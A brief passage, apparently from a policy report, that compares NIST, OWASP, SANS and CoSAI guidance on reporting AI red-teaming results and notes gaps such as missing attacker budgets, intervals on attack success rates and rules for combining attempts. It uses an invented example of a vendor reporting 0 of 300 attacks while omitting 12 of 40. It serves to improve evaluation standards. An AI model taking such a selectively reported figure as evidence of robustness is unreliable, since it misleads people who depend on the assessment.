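Evidence of process is the only item that NIST, OWASP, SANS or CoSAI covers in full. None of them asks for the attacker's budget, requires an interval to be reported with an attack success rate, or sets a date on which a result lapses. They also have no finished rule for combining attempts.

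These gaps would let a vendor publish the invented assistant's result of 0 out of 300 and leave out its 12 out of 40. If the final AISVS keeps the draft's levels, the vendor could do this and still meet Level 2, which OWASP considers the minimum for most production systems. NIST could most easily close the gaps, because AI 800-2 is still a draft and already covers how to run an evaluation.
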